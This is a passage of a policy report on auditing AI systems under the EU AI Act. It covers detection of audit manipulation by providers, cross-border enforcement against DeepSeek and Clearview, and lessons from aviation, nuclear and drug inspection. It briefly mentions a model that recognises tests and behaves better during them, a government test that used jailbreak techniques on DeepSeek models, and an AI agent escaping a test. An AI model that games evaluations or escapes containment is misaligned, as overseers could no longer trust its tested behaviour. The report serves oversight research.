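| The same, with the gap brought down to the limit | About 50% | 10 of 2,000 | 2% |

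The calculation for 220 changes also works only if the tolerance is above about 21 points, because the provider has to push the gap that far below the limit and a gap can't be smaller than zero. Few authorities would accept a hiring tool with a 21-point gap. With a tolerance of five points, the provider could at most remove its whole six-point gap. That would take 60 changes and give the auditor an 11% chance of catching it. Even a perfectly fair tool would fail an audit of this size by chance about a quarter of the time.

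A larger audit would be fairer to honest providers, but it would also reduce the safety margin a cheating provider needs. If the auditor picked 4,000 of the 20,000 CVs, the formula would give 762 changes, a much smaller share of the answers. The chance of detection would be 14%. Much of the 37% therefore comes from the imprecision of a small audit.

Godinot and colleagues tested the protocol in simulations with data on credit card customers, criminal defendants and hateful posts. The simulated provider tried to hide half of its bias. With 50 verification queries, hiding the audit set raised the chance of detection from 20% to 36% for sex bias in the credit data, and from 68% to 90% for racial bias in the data on defendants. For the hateful posts, where the smaller group made up 8% of the data, the chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

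The chance of detection roughly doubled in most cases, but this follows from how the researchers set up the comparison. In the ordinary audit, the provider hid half of its gap. In the hidden audit, the tolerance was always too small for the safety margin in the formula, so the researchers had the provider remove the whole gap, which requires about twice the share of changes. They did not test a provider willing to risk failing.

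The protocol is still worth having because it prevents the provider from fixing only the answers that count toward the audit. An authority should combine it with many verification queries and a much larger penalty for manipulation than for failing the audit. But the provider knows all 2,000 candidates, and the protocol doesn't stop it from running a fairer tool on all of them and keeping the biased tool for its customers.

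### Knowing the right answers in advance

An auditor may be able to spot manipulation without knowing what answers the tool gives its customers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the auditor privately collect examples with known correct answers. A provider that changes its answers to look fair will usually get some of these examples wrong. If a tool's error rate in the audit is much higher than a competent tool's should be, the auditor has reason to suspect that the provider changed the answers.

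This works only if the examples stay secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always find a set of answers that is both plausible and fair. A public dataset therefore gives an authority no protection.

Secrecy is not always enough either. In tests on American employment data and photographs of celebrities, a provider could typically hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. When the researchers increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000, the amount of bias the provider could hide shrank towards zero for one easy task, recognising whether the person in a photograph was smiling. For the other tasks, some always remained. Good models rarely make mistakes about smiles, so a few extra errors are easy to notice. Predicting whether someone has a job is much harder, so an auditor has to tolerate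 many accidental errors and can miss deliberate ones.

Hiring tools are harder to test this way. An authority has no record of how rejected applicants would have performed, so it would have to treat expert recruiters' opinions as the correct answers. Recruiters often disagree, and their opinions may share the tool's bias. The method should work better for a chatbot that answers factual questions or a tool that checks whether applicants hold a required licence.

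### Comparing the audit with what customers receive

A more direct method is to obtain the answers that customers receive and compare them with the answers in the audit, as the road tests did for cars. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that this comparison is also necessary. An auditor who has only the interface that the provider built for audits cannot detect any manipulation that makes the answers look fair, however many queries the auditor sends. They point to the 2024 European elections, when researchers found that TikTok's official data interface did not match its public one.

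An official who can submit the same CVs both ways can in effect make one verification query per CV. If the tool always gives a CV the same score when it is submitted the same way, comparing all 400 would reveal both changed answers, and comparing a random 100 would have a 44% chance of revealing at least one.

The two sources usually won't match perfectly even if the provider is honest. The audit interface may have a field for an applicant's sex, for example, while the employer's version has only the CV, so the official has to guess the sex from the first name. Suppose such guesses and other harmless differences cause 6% of comparisons to disagree. The official would then expect about six mismatches in 100 comparisons, and could treat 11 or more as suspicious, because an honest provider would produce that many less than 5% of the time. If the provider had changed 15% of its answers, the official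 would see about 19 mismatches and almost certainly notice, but if it had changed only two answers in 400, the results would look like those of an honest provider.

In the published experiment, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated a very biased model that predicts whether people have a high income and gives women a favourable answer only 24% as often as men. To reach 80%, the American benchmark, the provider had to change about a third of the unfavourable answers for women. The auditor guessed people's sex from the last letter of their first names and was right 94.2% of the time. With 127 comparisons out of 750 queries, the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time. With about 340 comparisons, it almost always did. The paper's formula gives nearly 100% for 127 comparisons, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many comparisons an authority would need.

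The provider must not supply the figure for how many harmless mismatches to expect. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that a provider could set this figure just high enough to hide its manipulation. An authority should obtain the figure independently, for example from census data on first names.

The authority also has to stop the provider from recognising it when it poses as a customer. It can change its internet address and imitate the habits of ordinary users, or ask several employers for decisions that the tool has already made. Old decisions are especially useful because the tool made them before the provider knew about the audit, but the authority has to check that the tool has not changed since. Some differences are unintentional. Godinot and colleagues note that Facebook changed its algorithm during a 2020 study of political polarisation without telling the researchers.

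### Why some models are harder to audit

A provider can also behave honestly during the audit and switch models afterwards. The auditor could repeat the same questions later, but a careful provider would make sure the new model gives the same answers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies how much the auditor's questions limit what the provider can do with every other input.

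How much an auditor learns from each question depends on how flexible the model is. Suppose a tool can only add up points for experience and education and approve everyone above a cut-off. If experience earns points and the tool approves someone with five years of it, it must also approve an otherwise identical person with six. Each answer therefore gives the auditor information about many other applicants. The auditor can use this information through adaptive querying, which means choosing each question in light of the earlier answers. Yan and Zhang's method picks the questions on which the models still consistent with those answers disagree most, so it may need far fewer questions than random sampling.

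A model at the other extreme is flexible enough to fit any set of answers. If there are 10,000 possible applicants, it could in effect memorise the auditor's 400 CVs and treat the other 9,600 applicants however the provider likes. The auditor then can't infer anything about one applicant from the answer about another. Godinot and colleagues prove that no way of choosing questions, adaptive or otherwise, can do better than random sampling against such a model.

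Modern AI models are closer to this extreme. Experiments with common tabular-data models confirmed that the more flexible ones are harder to audit in this way. Adaptive methods also require the auditor to train many models of the same type as the provider's, which is impractical when the models are large.

The result assumes that the auditor never asks anything new after the audit. An authority that returns unannounced with a fresh random sample can detect the switch, because the provider can't have prepared answers to questions it has never seen. For an authority with limited staff, several small audits spread over a year may therefore be better protection than one sophisticated audit. Godinot and colleagues conclude instead that regulators need more than black-box access.

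### Testing whether a service runs the declared model

If the authority has a trustworthy record of what a model should do, it can test whether the live service is running that model. The record may be the authority's own copy of the model, or a model that the provider has named and anyone can download. This test also helps with the deployment gap that cryptographic proofs leave open.

If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the official can send both versions the same CVs and look for differences. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the official has to compare how often each answer occurs. Suppose the declared model recommends a certain applicant in 70% of runs, and a cheaper substitute would do so in 60%. The official needs about 350 answers from each, by the usual sample-size formula, to have an 80% chance of telling them apart with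 a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the official has already run the authority's copy often enough to know that its rate is 70%, about 170 answers from the live service are enough.

Longer answers contain more information than a yes or no. The official can collect a batch of texts from each source and calculate how similar the texts are within each batch and between the two. If both batches come from the same model, a text from one should resemble the texts in the other as much as those in its own. To find out whether a difference could be due to chance, the official mixes all the texts, divides them at random into two batches and repeats the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the random divisions produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

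A provider can make the substitution harder to detect by using the cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so for one request in five, the recommendation rate in the example falls from 70% to 68%, and the official needs about 4,200 answers to detect the change, instead of 170. A provider might use the cheaper model only at busy times, so the official should spread the queries over the day and the week.

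Hidden instructions, filters and the rounding of numbers on different machines can all make a live service answer differently from the authority's copy of the same model, so a difference does not show that the provider has acted dishonestly. The authority should run its copy with the same settings and instructions as the live service, and ask the provider to explain any difference that remains. When only the company has a copy, as with most commercial models, an official can still save the model's answers to a fixed set of questions on the day of an audit and compare them with its answers a month later. This can show that something has changed, but not whether the earlier answers were genuine.

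If the official finds no difference, the service is probably running the declared model, at least for the account the official used. The declared model may still be biased. The comparison would also miss a model that recognises tests and behaves better during them, because the authority's copy and the live service would both behave better when tested.

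## Investigating providers in other countries

An authority can run most outside tests from its own offices, wherever the provider is. But to find out why a product treats people differently, or whether the provider switched versions on purpose, officials need records and staff that may be in California or Hangzhou. The AI Act covers any company that puts an AI system or model on the EU market, and any foreign company whose system produces results that people use in the EU, though it doesn't give officials a right to enter those companies' offices abroad.

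### What stands in the way

Under *Article 75a*, AI Office officials can enter only premises "located in the Union". Suppose an American firm sells its hiring tool to European employers online and has no office in Europe. The Office can order it to hand over its version history, but if the firm refuses, officials can't copy its files or question its engineers on site. If the firm had a sales office in Dublin, officials could inspect it. Their power to examine records there would arguably cover files on an American server that the Dublin staff can open, but a sales team probably couldn't open the training data.

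Foreign law may also forbid a company to answer. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign law enforcement body without the government's approval. The EU also restricts foreign orders for personal data, so it would be hard for its officials to call such laws illegitimate. In 2024 the European Commission searched the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies. It demanded employees' mailboxes stored on servers in China, and Nuctech argued that Chinese law prevented it from complying. The president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand while the case continued. The ruling was provisional and wasn't about AI law, but it suggests that a company with EU offices can't refuse such a demand just by citing a foreign law.

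A third obstacle is that the product may differ between countries. A provider might switch off emotion analysis of video interviews for its EU customers, because the Act bans it at work, and leave it on elsewhere. That would be lawful, but a Spanish subsidiary might still get the banned feature by using its American parent's account. An official in Madrid therefore can't rely on an American test of the tool, and should test it through the accounts that Spanish recruiters use.

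Finally, an authority may have no provider to contact. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has released models under a licence that lets anyone download, change and reuse them. Christakis reports in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that a search for one of them on Hugging Face returns more than 1,000 derived models, some of which could run hidden code on a user's computer. A firm that builds a hiring tool from such a copy is the tool's provider, so an authority can question it. But the firm may know nothing about how the model was trained, and whoever altered the copy may have used an anonymous account. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training, and most altered copies fall well below that threshold.

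Open weights make testing easier because a regulator can run the model without anyone's permission. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers and tried 17 known techniques for getting around safeguards. According to Christakis, the models complied with 94% to 100% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 5% to 12% for American models. But such a test can't show what DeepSeek does with the messages people type into its chatbot.

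### Representatives and help from other authorities

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it sells a high-risk system there. Providers of general-purpose models have the same duty, unless their models are open-source and don't pose EU-level risks. For a high-risk system, the representative must keep the technical documentation for ten years and give authorities the information they need, including logs that the provider controls. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the authority.

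Requiring a representative gives officials an address inside the EU and someone they can fine. But the representative for a hiring tool's provider may be a small service company that has the technical file and has never seen the code. It can't tell whether the test results in the file are genuine, and if the provider stops replying, it can do little except resign.

The companies that most need investigating may be the least likely to appoint a representative. European regulators found that neither DeepSeek nor Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, had appointed the one required by data protection law. Italy fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000 in July 2026, partly for appointing its representative late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. It is at least easy to prove that a provider has no representative. Once the high-risk rules apply, an authority will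 be able to ban a system from the market if its provider persistently fails to appoint a representative or make the technical documentation available. This is the closest the Act comes to barring sale until officials get access.

The AI Office can also ask a national authority to inspect a company on its behalf. The inspectors use their powers under national law and know the local courts and police. Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so much of this work could fall to Irish officials. Under Article 75a, the national authority "may" carry out the inspection but is not required to, and it can inspect only on its own territory. The Office can reclaim its costs from a company that has broken the rules, which should make expensive inspections easier to justify.

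Officials who need evidence from abroad can ask a foreign authority for help. The US SAFE WEB Act lets the Federal Trade Commission use its investigative powers for a foreign agency if the conduct under investigation resembles something that American consumer law prohibits. A European authority would therefore be more likely to get help if a provider had lied to customers about its tool's accuracy than if it had merely failed to draw up a technical file, which American law doesn't require. The foreign authority must also be willing to help, which is unlikely if its government regards the investigation as an attack on a national industry.

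In a joint investigation, several regulators share staff and compare the company's answers, but each usually still has to issue its own order and defend it in its own courts. Sharing evidence can also be difficult. Under Article 75a, the AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it couldn't simply give its file to a foreign privacy regulator.

### App-store removal and blocking

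If a provider won't cooperate, an authority can try to keep its product away from users. App stores are a convenient place to start because Apple and Google have European offices and respond to formal orders. Removing an app stops most new installations, but it doesn't affect the website or the copies already on people's phones.

Under the EU's market surveillance regulation of 2019, an authority can order restrictions on access to a website only if nothing else would eliminate a serious risk. A missing document would rarely meet that test. Users can also get around a block with software that makes them appear to be in another country.

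Blocking a product can also deprive the authority of evidence. Officials can no longer test the product as ordinary local customers, and the company has less reason to answer their questions. The authority should therefore save its test results and order the company to retain its logs before blocking the product.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025, and Italy's data protection authority banned it within three days of first questioning the two companies that run it. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the authority asked the companies for information on 28 January. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that EU data protection law did not apply to them.

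On 30 January, officials found that the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores, but the website was still open and registered users could still log in. The authority concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy and ordered it to stop processing their data immediately.

The officials could establish these violations without seeing anything inside the company. DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English, didn't give a legal basis for each use of people's data, and disclosed that the company stored the data in China. The company also had no EU representative and had not properly answered the authority's questions. But the authority had learned little about what happened to users' messages once they reached DeepSeek.

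South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took about 11 weeks to investigate DeepSeek. It announced the investigation on 7 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in mid-February, but existing users could keep using the app, as Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* reported at the time.

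The investigation found that DeepSeek had sent the text of users' messages, along with information about their devices and networks, to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. DeepSeek said it used the affiliate's cloud services to improve security and the user experience. The regulator told DeepSeek that sending the messages was unnecessary, and confirmed that it had stopped on 10 April. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) gives the regulator's estimate that this may have affected about 1.5 million users. That figure equals the service's roughly 50,000 daily users multiplied by the 30 days it ran, so it may count someone who used the service every day 30 times. The true number of people was probably much lower.

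The regulator recommended that DeepSeek delete the messages it had transferred, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and publish a privacy policy in Korean. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) explained that such recommendations are not binding but take effect as an order if the company accepts them within ten days. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that DeepSeek accepted some of them, published the Korean policy on 28 April and resumed downloads. The regulator closed the case in November.

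Less changed in Europe. According to Christakis, DeepSeek appointed an EU representative in late May 2025, only after the Greek authority took action. It now lets users opt out of having their data used for training, but he doubts that European authorities can check whether it respects their choice. It still stores Europeans' data in China. The Italian ban was still in force after a year, and DeepSeek's downloads grew by 960% during the months when regulators put the most pressure on it.

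Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content, but both declined to remove it from their app stores. Several European authorities had also accused DeepSeek of unlawfully "transferring" data to China. Christakis thinks this argument was weak because, under European guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from users isn't making a transfer. The company still has other duties, such as keeping the data secure.

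Christakis attributes DeepSeek's cooperation in South Korea to the regulator's record, which includes ordering companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. DeepSeek may instead have cooperated because the South Korean regulator asked for less. It could make the changes within weeks and keep its servers in China, whereas Italy told it to stop processing people's data altogether. Comparing two countries isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Still, South Korea's slower investigation revealed where users' messages had gone, which the Italian authority had not found out in three days.

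### Clearview AI and its unpaid fines

Clearview AI collects photographs of faces from the internet and lets police forces search them. A customer uploads a picture of someone and receives similar faces, with links to the pages they came from. The company has told European regulators that EU law doesn't apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. The regulators reply that the law does apply because the company's database contains Europeans' faces.

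| Authority | Penalty | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | Clearview did not challenge it |
| Greece, 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid in September 2024 |
| France, 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 | Unpaid in September 2024 |
| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if violations continued | Clearview called the decision unenforceable |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | £7.5 million | Clearview appealed |

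France added the €5.2 million because Clearview sent no proof within two months that it had obeyed an order to delete people's data, according to EDPB's *Facial recognition*, a notice from the board that coordinates EU data protection authorities. The Dutch case began with the regulator's own investigation and complaints from the public. EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* lists Clearview's failure to answer two people who had asked for their data as one of the violations. The regulator could establish that failure without access to Clearview's computers.

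EU authorities have imposed €95.7 million in penalties on Clearview. The company had not paid the French and Greek fines as of Computable's *AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning* (2024), and no payment of any of the EU fines is publicly known. noyb, a privacy campaign group, says that Clearview has ignored the EU decisions and that the authorities have found no way to enforce them. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign fines, so a European authority needs to find assets or people within its reach. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* reported that the Dutch regulator has considered holding Clearview's directors personally liable. noyb has filed a criminal complaint in Austria, and Clearview's managers could face prison as a result if they travel to Europe.

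The United Kingdom is the only one of these countries where Clearview contested the fine in court. UK data protection law covers a company abroad if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. In 2023 a tribunal found that the regulator had no jurisdiction, because Clearview served foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal disagreed in October 2025. According to the official summary of its decision, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), automatically collecting and sorting images for later use can count as monitoring, even if no human is watching. The law also covers a company whose processing relates to monitoring by its customers.

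Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company denies monitoring behaviour and says an order to delete data could end its business. Clearview also argues that its work for foreign states falls outside UK law. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports the reply of Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the regulator, that only governments can claim such an exemption. At the time of the hearing, more than four years after the fine, the courts were still deciding whether the regulator could act and had not ruled on whether Clearview had broken the law.

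Canadian regulators have done better in court. The federal privacy commissioner and three provincial ones investigated Clearview together, and it stopped operating in Canada in July 2020. In 2021 the commissioners found that Clearview had broken the law and told it to stop collecting Canadians' images and delete those it had. Clearview argued that provincial law no longer covered it because it had left. Courts in Quebec and British Columbia rejected such arguments in 2026, and Alberta's Court of Appeal did the same on 4 December. According to *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law* (Mach, 2026), the Alberta court relied on Clearview's earlier sales in the province and on a business model that necessarily involved collecting Albertans' images.

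In litigation in Illinois, Clearview agreed to take steps to stop collecting the faces of the state's residents and to block searches for them. When British Columbia's commissioner asked for similar measures, the company said it could not take them but did not explain why, according to Canadian Lawyer. An engineer with access to Clearview's systems could check that claim, but the commissioner had no way to send one. Regulators would have the same problem checking a claim that Clearview had deleted Canadians' images. They could ask volunteers to request their own data, but if Clearview replied that it held none, regulators would still be relying on the company's word.

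### How American inspectors gained access to Chinese audits

American financial regulators overcame a similar obstacle. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, including firms abroad. For more than a decade, China did not let it fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, saying that audit files might contain state secrets. Meanwhile, American investors were buying shares in about 200 Chinese companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not check. One of these companies, the coffee chain Luckin, admitted in 2020 that it had invented about $300 million of sales.

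In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If the PCAOB could not inspect a company's auditor for three years in a row, trading in the company's shares in the United States had to stop. Congress later cut the period to two years. The law put pressure on the Chinese companies and, through them, on the Chinese government, which was refusing access.

In August 2022, China signed an agreement that allowed the PCAOB to choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete files and interview staff. More than 30 of its inspectors then worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their files may have been among the most sensitive, so the threat of delisting seems to have led some companies to leave as well as helping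 inspectors gain access.

PCAOB inspectors examined eight audits, four at KPMG's firm in mainland China and four at PwC's firm in Hong Kong. In seven of them, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, compared with about 40% of audits across all the firms the PCAOB inspected that year. At that rate, the chance of finding at least seven deficient audits among eight would have been under 1%. The inspectors chose audits partly for their risk, so these eight don't represent all Chinese audits, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were false. The PCAOB said that first inspections in other countries had found similar problems.

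Access also exposed misconduct that nobody could have seen in the published accounts. In 2023 the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million after more than 1,000 of their staff shared answers to internal training tests.

### Foreign drug inspections and advance notice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories around the world that make medicines for the United States. It usually arrives at American factories unannounced, but it has often given foreign ones weeks of notice, sometimes as many as 12. Inspectors need visas and travel arrangements, and some have had to rely on interpreters supplied by the factory. Despite the advance notice, the FDA says it has found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home.

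In 2014 and 2015, the FDA tried inspecting drug factories in India with little or no notice. The share of inspections with the most serious outcome rose by almost 60%, according to the journalist Katherine Eban, who wrote a book about the generic drug industry. Inspectors may have picked more suspicious factories for these visits, so the lack of notice may not explain the whole increase. But advance notice gives a factory time to clean up and destroy records. In 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad.

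A software company needs even less warning to prepare for an inspection, since it can replace, within minutes, the version of a hiring tool that an inspector will see. But AI regulators can test that tool without a visa or any notice. Asking for internal records does alert the company, so regulators should order it to retain data when they make their first request, or earlier.

The FDA can also act against a medicine without proving that anything is wrong with it, which would be a useful power for an AI authority. American law treats a medicine as adulterated, and so unlawful to sell, if its factory delays, limits or refuses an inspection. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model risks a fine if it refuses access, but no rule allows the model to be taken off the market for the refusal alone.

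### What leverage an AI regulator has

The PCAOB and the FDA could both stop a foreign company at a point that they or their government controlled, because companies need permission to trade on an American exchange and medicines have to pass through customs. A Chinese chatbot doesn't have to pass a similar checkpoint before someone in Milan can use it in a web browser.

Regulators have more leverage over foreign providers that sell to businesses. The provider of a hiring tool earns its European revenue from employers there, and an authority can order those employers to stop using the tool. The largest model companies also have European offices and paying customers, which helps to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the AI Office's questions. The provider of a free chatbot that earns little in Europe has less to lose, and Clearview, which has no EU customers, has almost nothing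 to lose.

Leverage also depends on how many countries act together. Suppose a provider earns €1 million a year in Portugal and €40 million across the EU, and expects full access for inspectors to cost it €5 million. The provider will probably leave Portugal if only Portugal threatens a ban, but will probably give inspectors access if the whole EU does. When one member state restricts a high-risk system because of the risks it poses, the AI Act requires the others to follow unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months. Data protection authorities can also act together, but Italy's ban on DeepSeek covered only people in Italy.

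None of this helps much with copied open-weight models. An authority can ask a hosting site to remove one, but people who have already downloaded it can keep using and sharing it. The authority then has to concentrate on the businesses that build products with the model.

### Cooperation and trade pressure

Governments have begun to cooperate on testing. A network founded in 2024 brings together AI institutes and similar bodies from ten members, including the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya. They have run joint tests of models and AI agents in several languages. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It develops testing methods and compares results, but it can't demand a company's files. Its members could still help a market surveillance authority by each running the same test on the same day, which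 would show whether a product differs between countries.

According to Uuk, the EU was renewing its push for a global AI agreement in November 2026. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen was pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and argued that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again. Three advocacy groups, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, asked EU leaders to back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. They also wanted the EU to build its own capacity to check what providers declare, for example about the computing power they use. Even without an agreement, this capacity would make officials less dependent on foreign authorities.

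The United States has treated European enforcement as a trade dispute. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign fines and rules that affect American technology companies. That August he threatened to restrict chip exports as well, and in December his trade representative named European companies that could face retaliation, including the French AI developer Mistral. The administration argues that EU digital rules discriminate against American companies and that the fines work like a tax on them. The EU replies that it has the right to regulate its own market and that its rules apply to every company that sells there, wherever it comes from.

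If most of the largest providers are American, a rule for the largest providers will mainly affect American companies, even if nobody intended that. But the investigations of DeepSeek in 13 European jurisdictions are evidence that European regulators don't pursue only American companies. It would be stronger evidence of discrimination if an authority punished an American provider for a violation and then ignored the same violation by a European one.

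Pressure of this kind could affect which cases the AI Office investigates. An early draft of its new powers over AI systems would have required it to open a case whenever it had reasonable grounds for suspicion. According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, member states made this optional, and under the final law the Office "may" open a case. A small office needs this freedom to choose its cases. But unless the Office publishes its reasons for dropping a case against a large American company, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the evidence was weak or the Commission feared a tariff.

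## What inspection in aviation, nuclear power, medical devices and pollution control shows

Regulators of aircraft, reactors, breast implants and textile mills have dealt for decades with companies that know more than the inspector and may gain by hiding it. Their systems differ in who inspects, who pays the inspectors, and what data the authority sees between visits:

| System | Who inspects | Who pays them | Data between visits |
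|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft design, United States | Federal officials and the manufacturer's own employees | Government for the officials, manufacturer for its employees | Incident reports and pooled flight recordings |
| Nuclear power plants, United States | Federal inspectors stationed at the plant | Plant owners, through fees to the regulator | Daily observation and quarterly safety figures |
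| Nuclear material, worldwide | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Member governments | Material accounts, cameras and seals |
| Higher-risk medical devices, EU | Private certifiers that the manufacturer chooses | Manufacturer | Incident and safety reports |
| Factory pollution, Gujarat, before its reform | Private auditors that the plant chose, and some state inspectors | Plant for the auditors, state for its inspectors | Very little |
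| AI hiring tools, New York City | Private auditors that the company chooses | Company | Complaints |

### Aviation: shared data and delegated checks

American pilots and airlines give the authorities far more information than inspectors could collect themselves. A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller who makes or sees a mistake can report it to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes names before sharing the report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. Many airlines also contribute recordings of routine flights to a shared programme, and the FAA generally agrees not to use them for punishment. Analysts can then spot a danger before it causes a crash, such as several airlines' planes approaching the same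 runway too steeply.

The FAA waives some penalties in exchange for information it would not otherwise get. An AI authority could do the same for near misses, such as an AI agent that briefly escapes from a test and harms nobody. The AI Office's assurance that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing offers less protection, because it does not rule out a fine. Immunity would be harder to justify when a hiring tool has already rejected qualified women, who may have legal claims.

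The FAA obtained much less information when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX. It lets some of a manufacturer's employees check designs on its behalf, partly because it has too few engineers to check everything itself. In 2018 and 2019, two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA and Boeing followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. According to BJTonline, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not report them to the FAA. Congressional investigators learned that a Boeing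 test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator. Federal guidance assumed a response time of four seconds, but no rule required Boeing to share the result.

The employees who did the checking had reasons not to report problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites internal surveys in which 39% of these employees perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. The House Transportation Committee (2020) said these employees had inherent conflicts of interest.

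Flying became much safer during decades of delegation, so the crashes do not show that a company's engineers can never check their own product. But the FAA could not judge a risk it had not heard about, and it lacked the detailed knowledge to ask. Congress limited delegation in 2020, but the inspector general still doubted that the FAA's oversight could identify the next serious problem at Boeing. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations.

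The AI Act relies on the company even more. The staff who assess a hiring tool before sale work only for its provider and have no duty to represent a regulator, and no official has to approve their conclusion.

### Nuclear power: resident inspectors and explicit goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally at least two per site. They have an office there and can go almost anywhere, and employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The regulator moves inspectors after seven years at most, to keep them from becoming too close to the people they inspect. Plant owners pay for the inspections through fees to the regulator, but the regulator chooses the inspectors, so an owner cannot replace a strict inspector with a lenient one.

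Inspectors based at a nuclear plant can still miss a fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving less than one centimetre of lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had grown for years while federal inspectors worked at the site. The owner had given the regulator misleading information about the lid, and later agreed to pay $28 million to resolve a criminal case.

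The AI Office's proposal for "embedded evaluation" resembles this system. It could suit the few companies that develop the most powerful models, because evaluators who stay for months can learn which records exist and whom to ask. But too many firms sell hiring software for regulators to station inspectors at each one.

International nuclear inspectors instead try to detect whether a country has diverted material that could go into a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets goals for how much missing material it wants to detect and how quickly. For plutonium, the amount is eight kilograms, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. The agency aims to detect the loss within about a month if the plutonium is already separated from spent fuel. For spent fuel, which takes longer to turn into a weapon, the goal is about three months.

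Inspectors check a plant's accounts much as a shop checks its stock:

missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The result is never exactly zero, because every measurement has an error. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the combined error has a standard deviation of 1%, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want a 90% chance of detecting a loss, the smallest loss they can reliably detect from the annual accounts is

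(1.64 + 1.28) × 80 ≈ 234 kilograms

That is about 29 times the goal. Because the goal is explicit, everyone can see that annual accounts aren't enough for such a plant. Inspectors have to take inventory more often and also rely on cameras and seals.

An AI authority could set a comparable goal, such as a 90% chance of detecting a five-point gap between men and women in any widely used hiring tool within three months of the gap appearing. By the usual formula, each test would need about 2,090 applications per group. Testing 200 tools every quarter would therefore take about 3.3 million applications a year. An authority that can't manage this could choose a ten-point gap or a longer delay, and the public would know what it was likely to miss.

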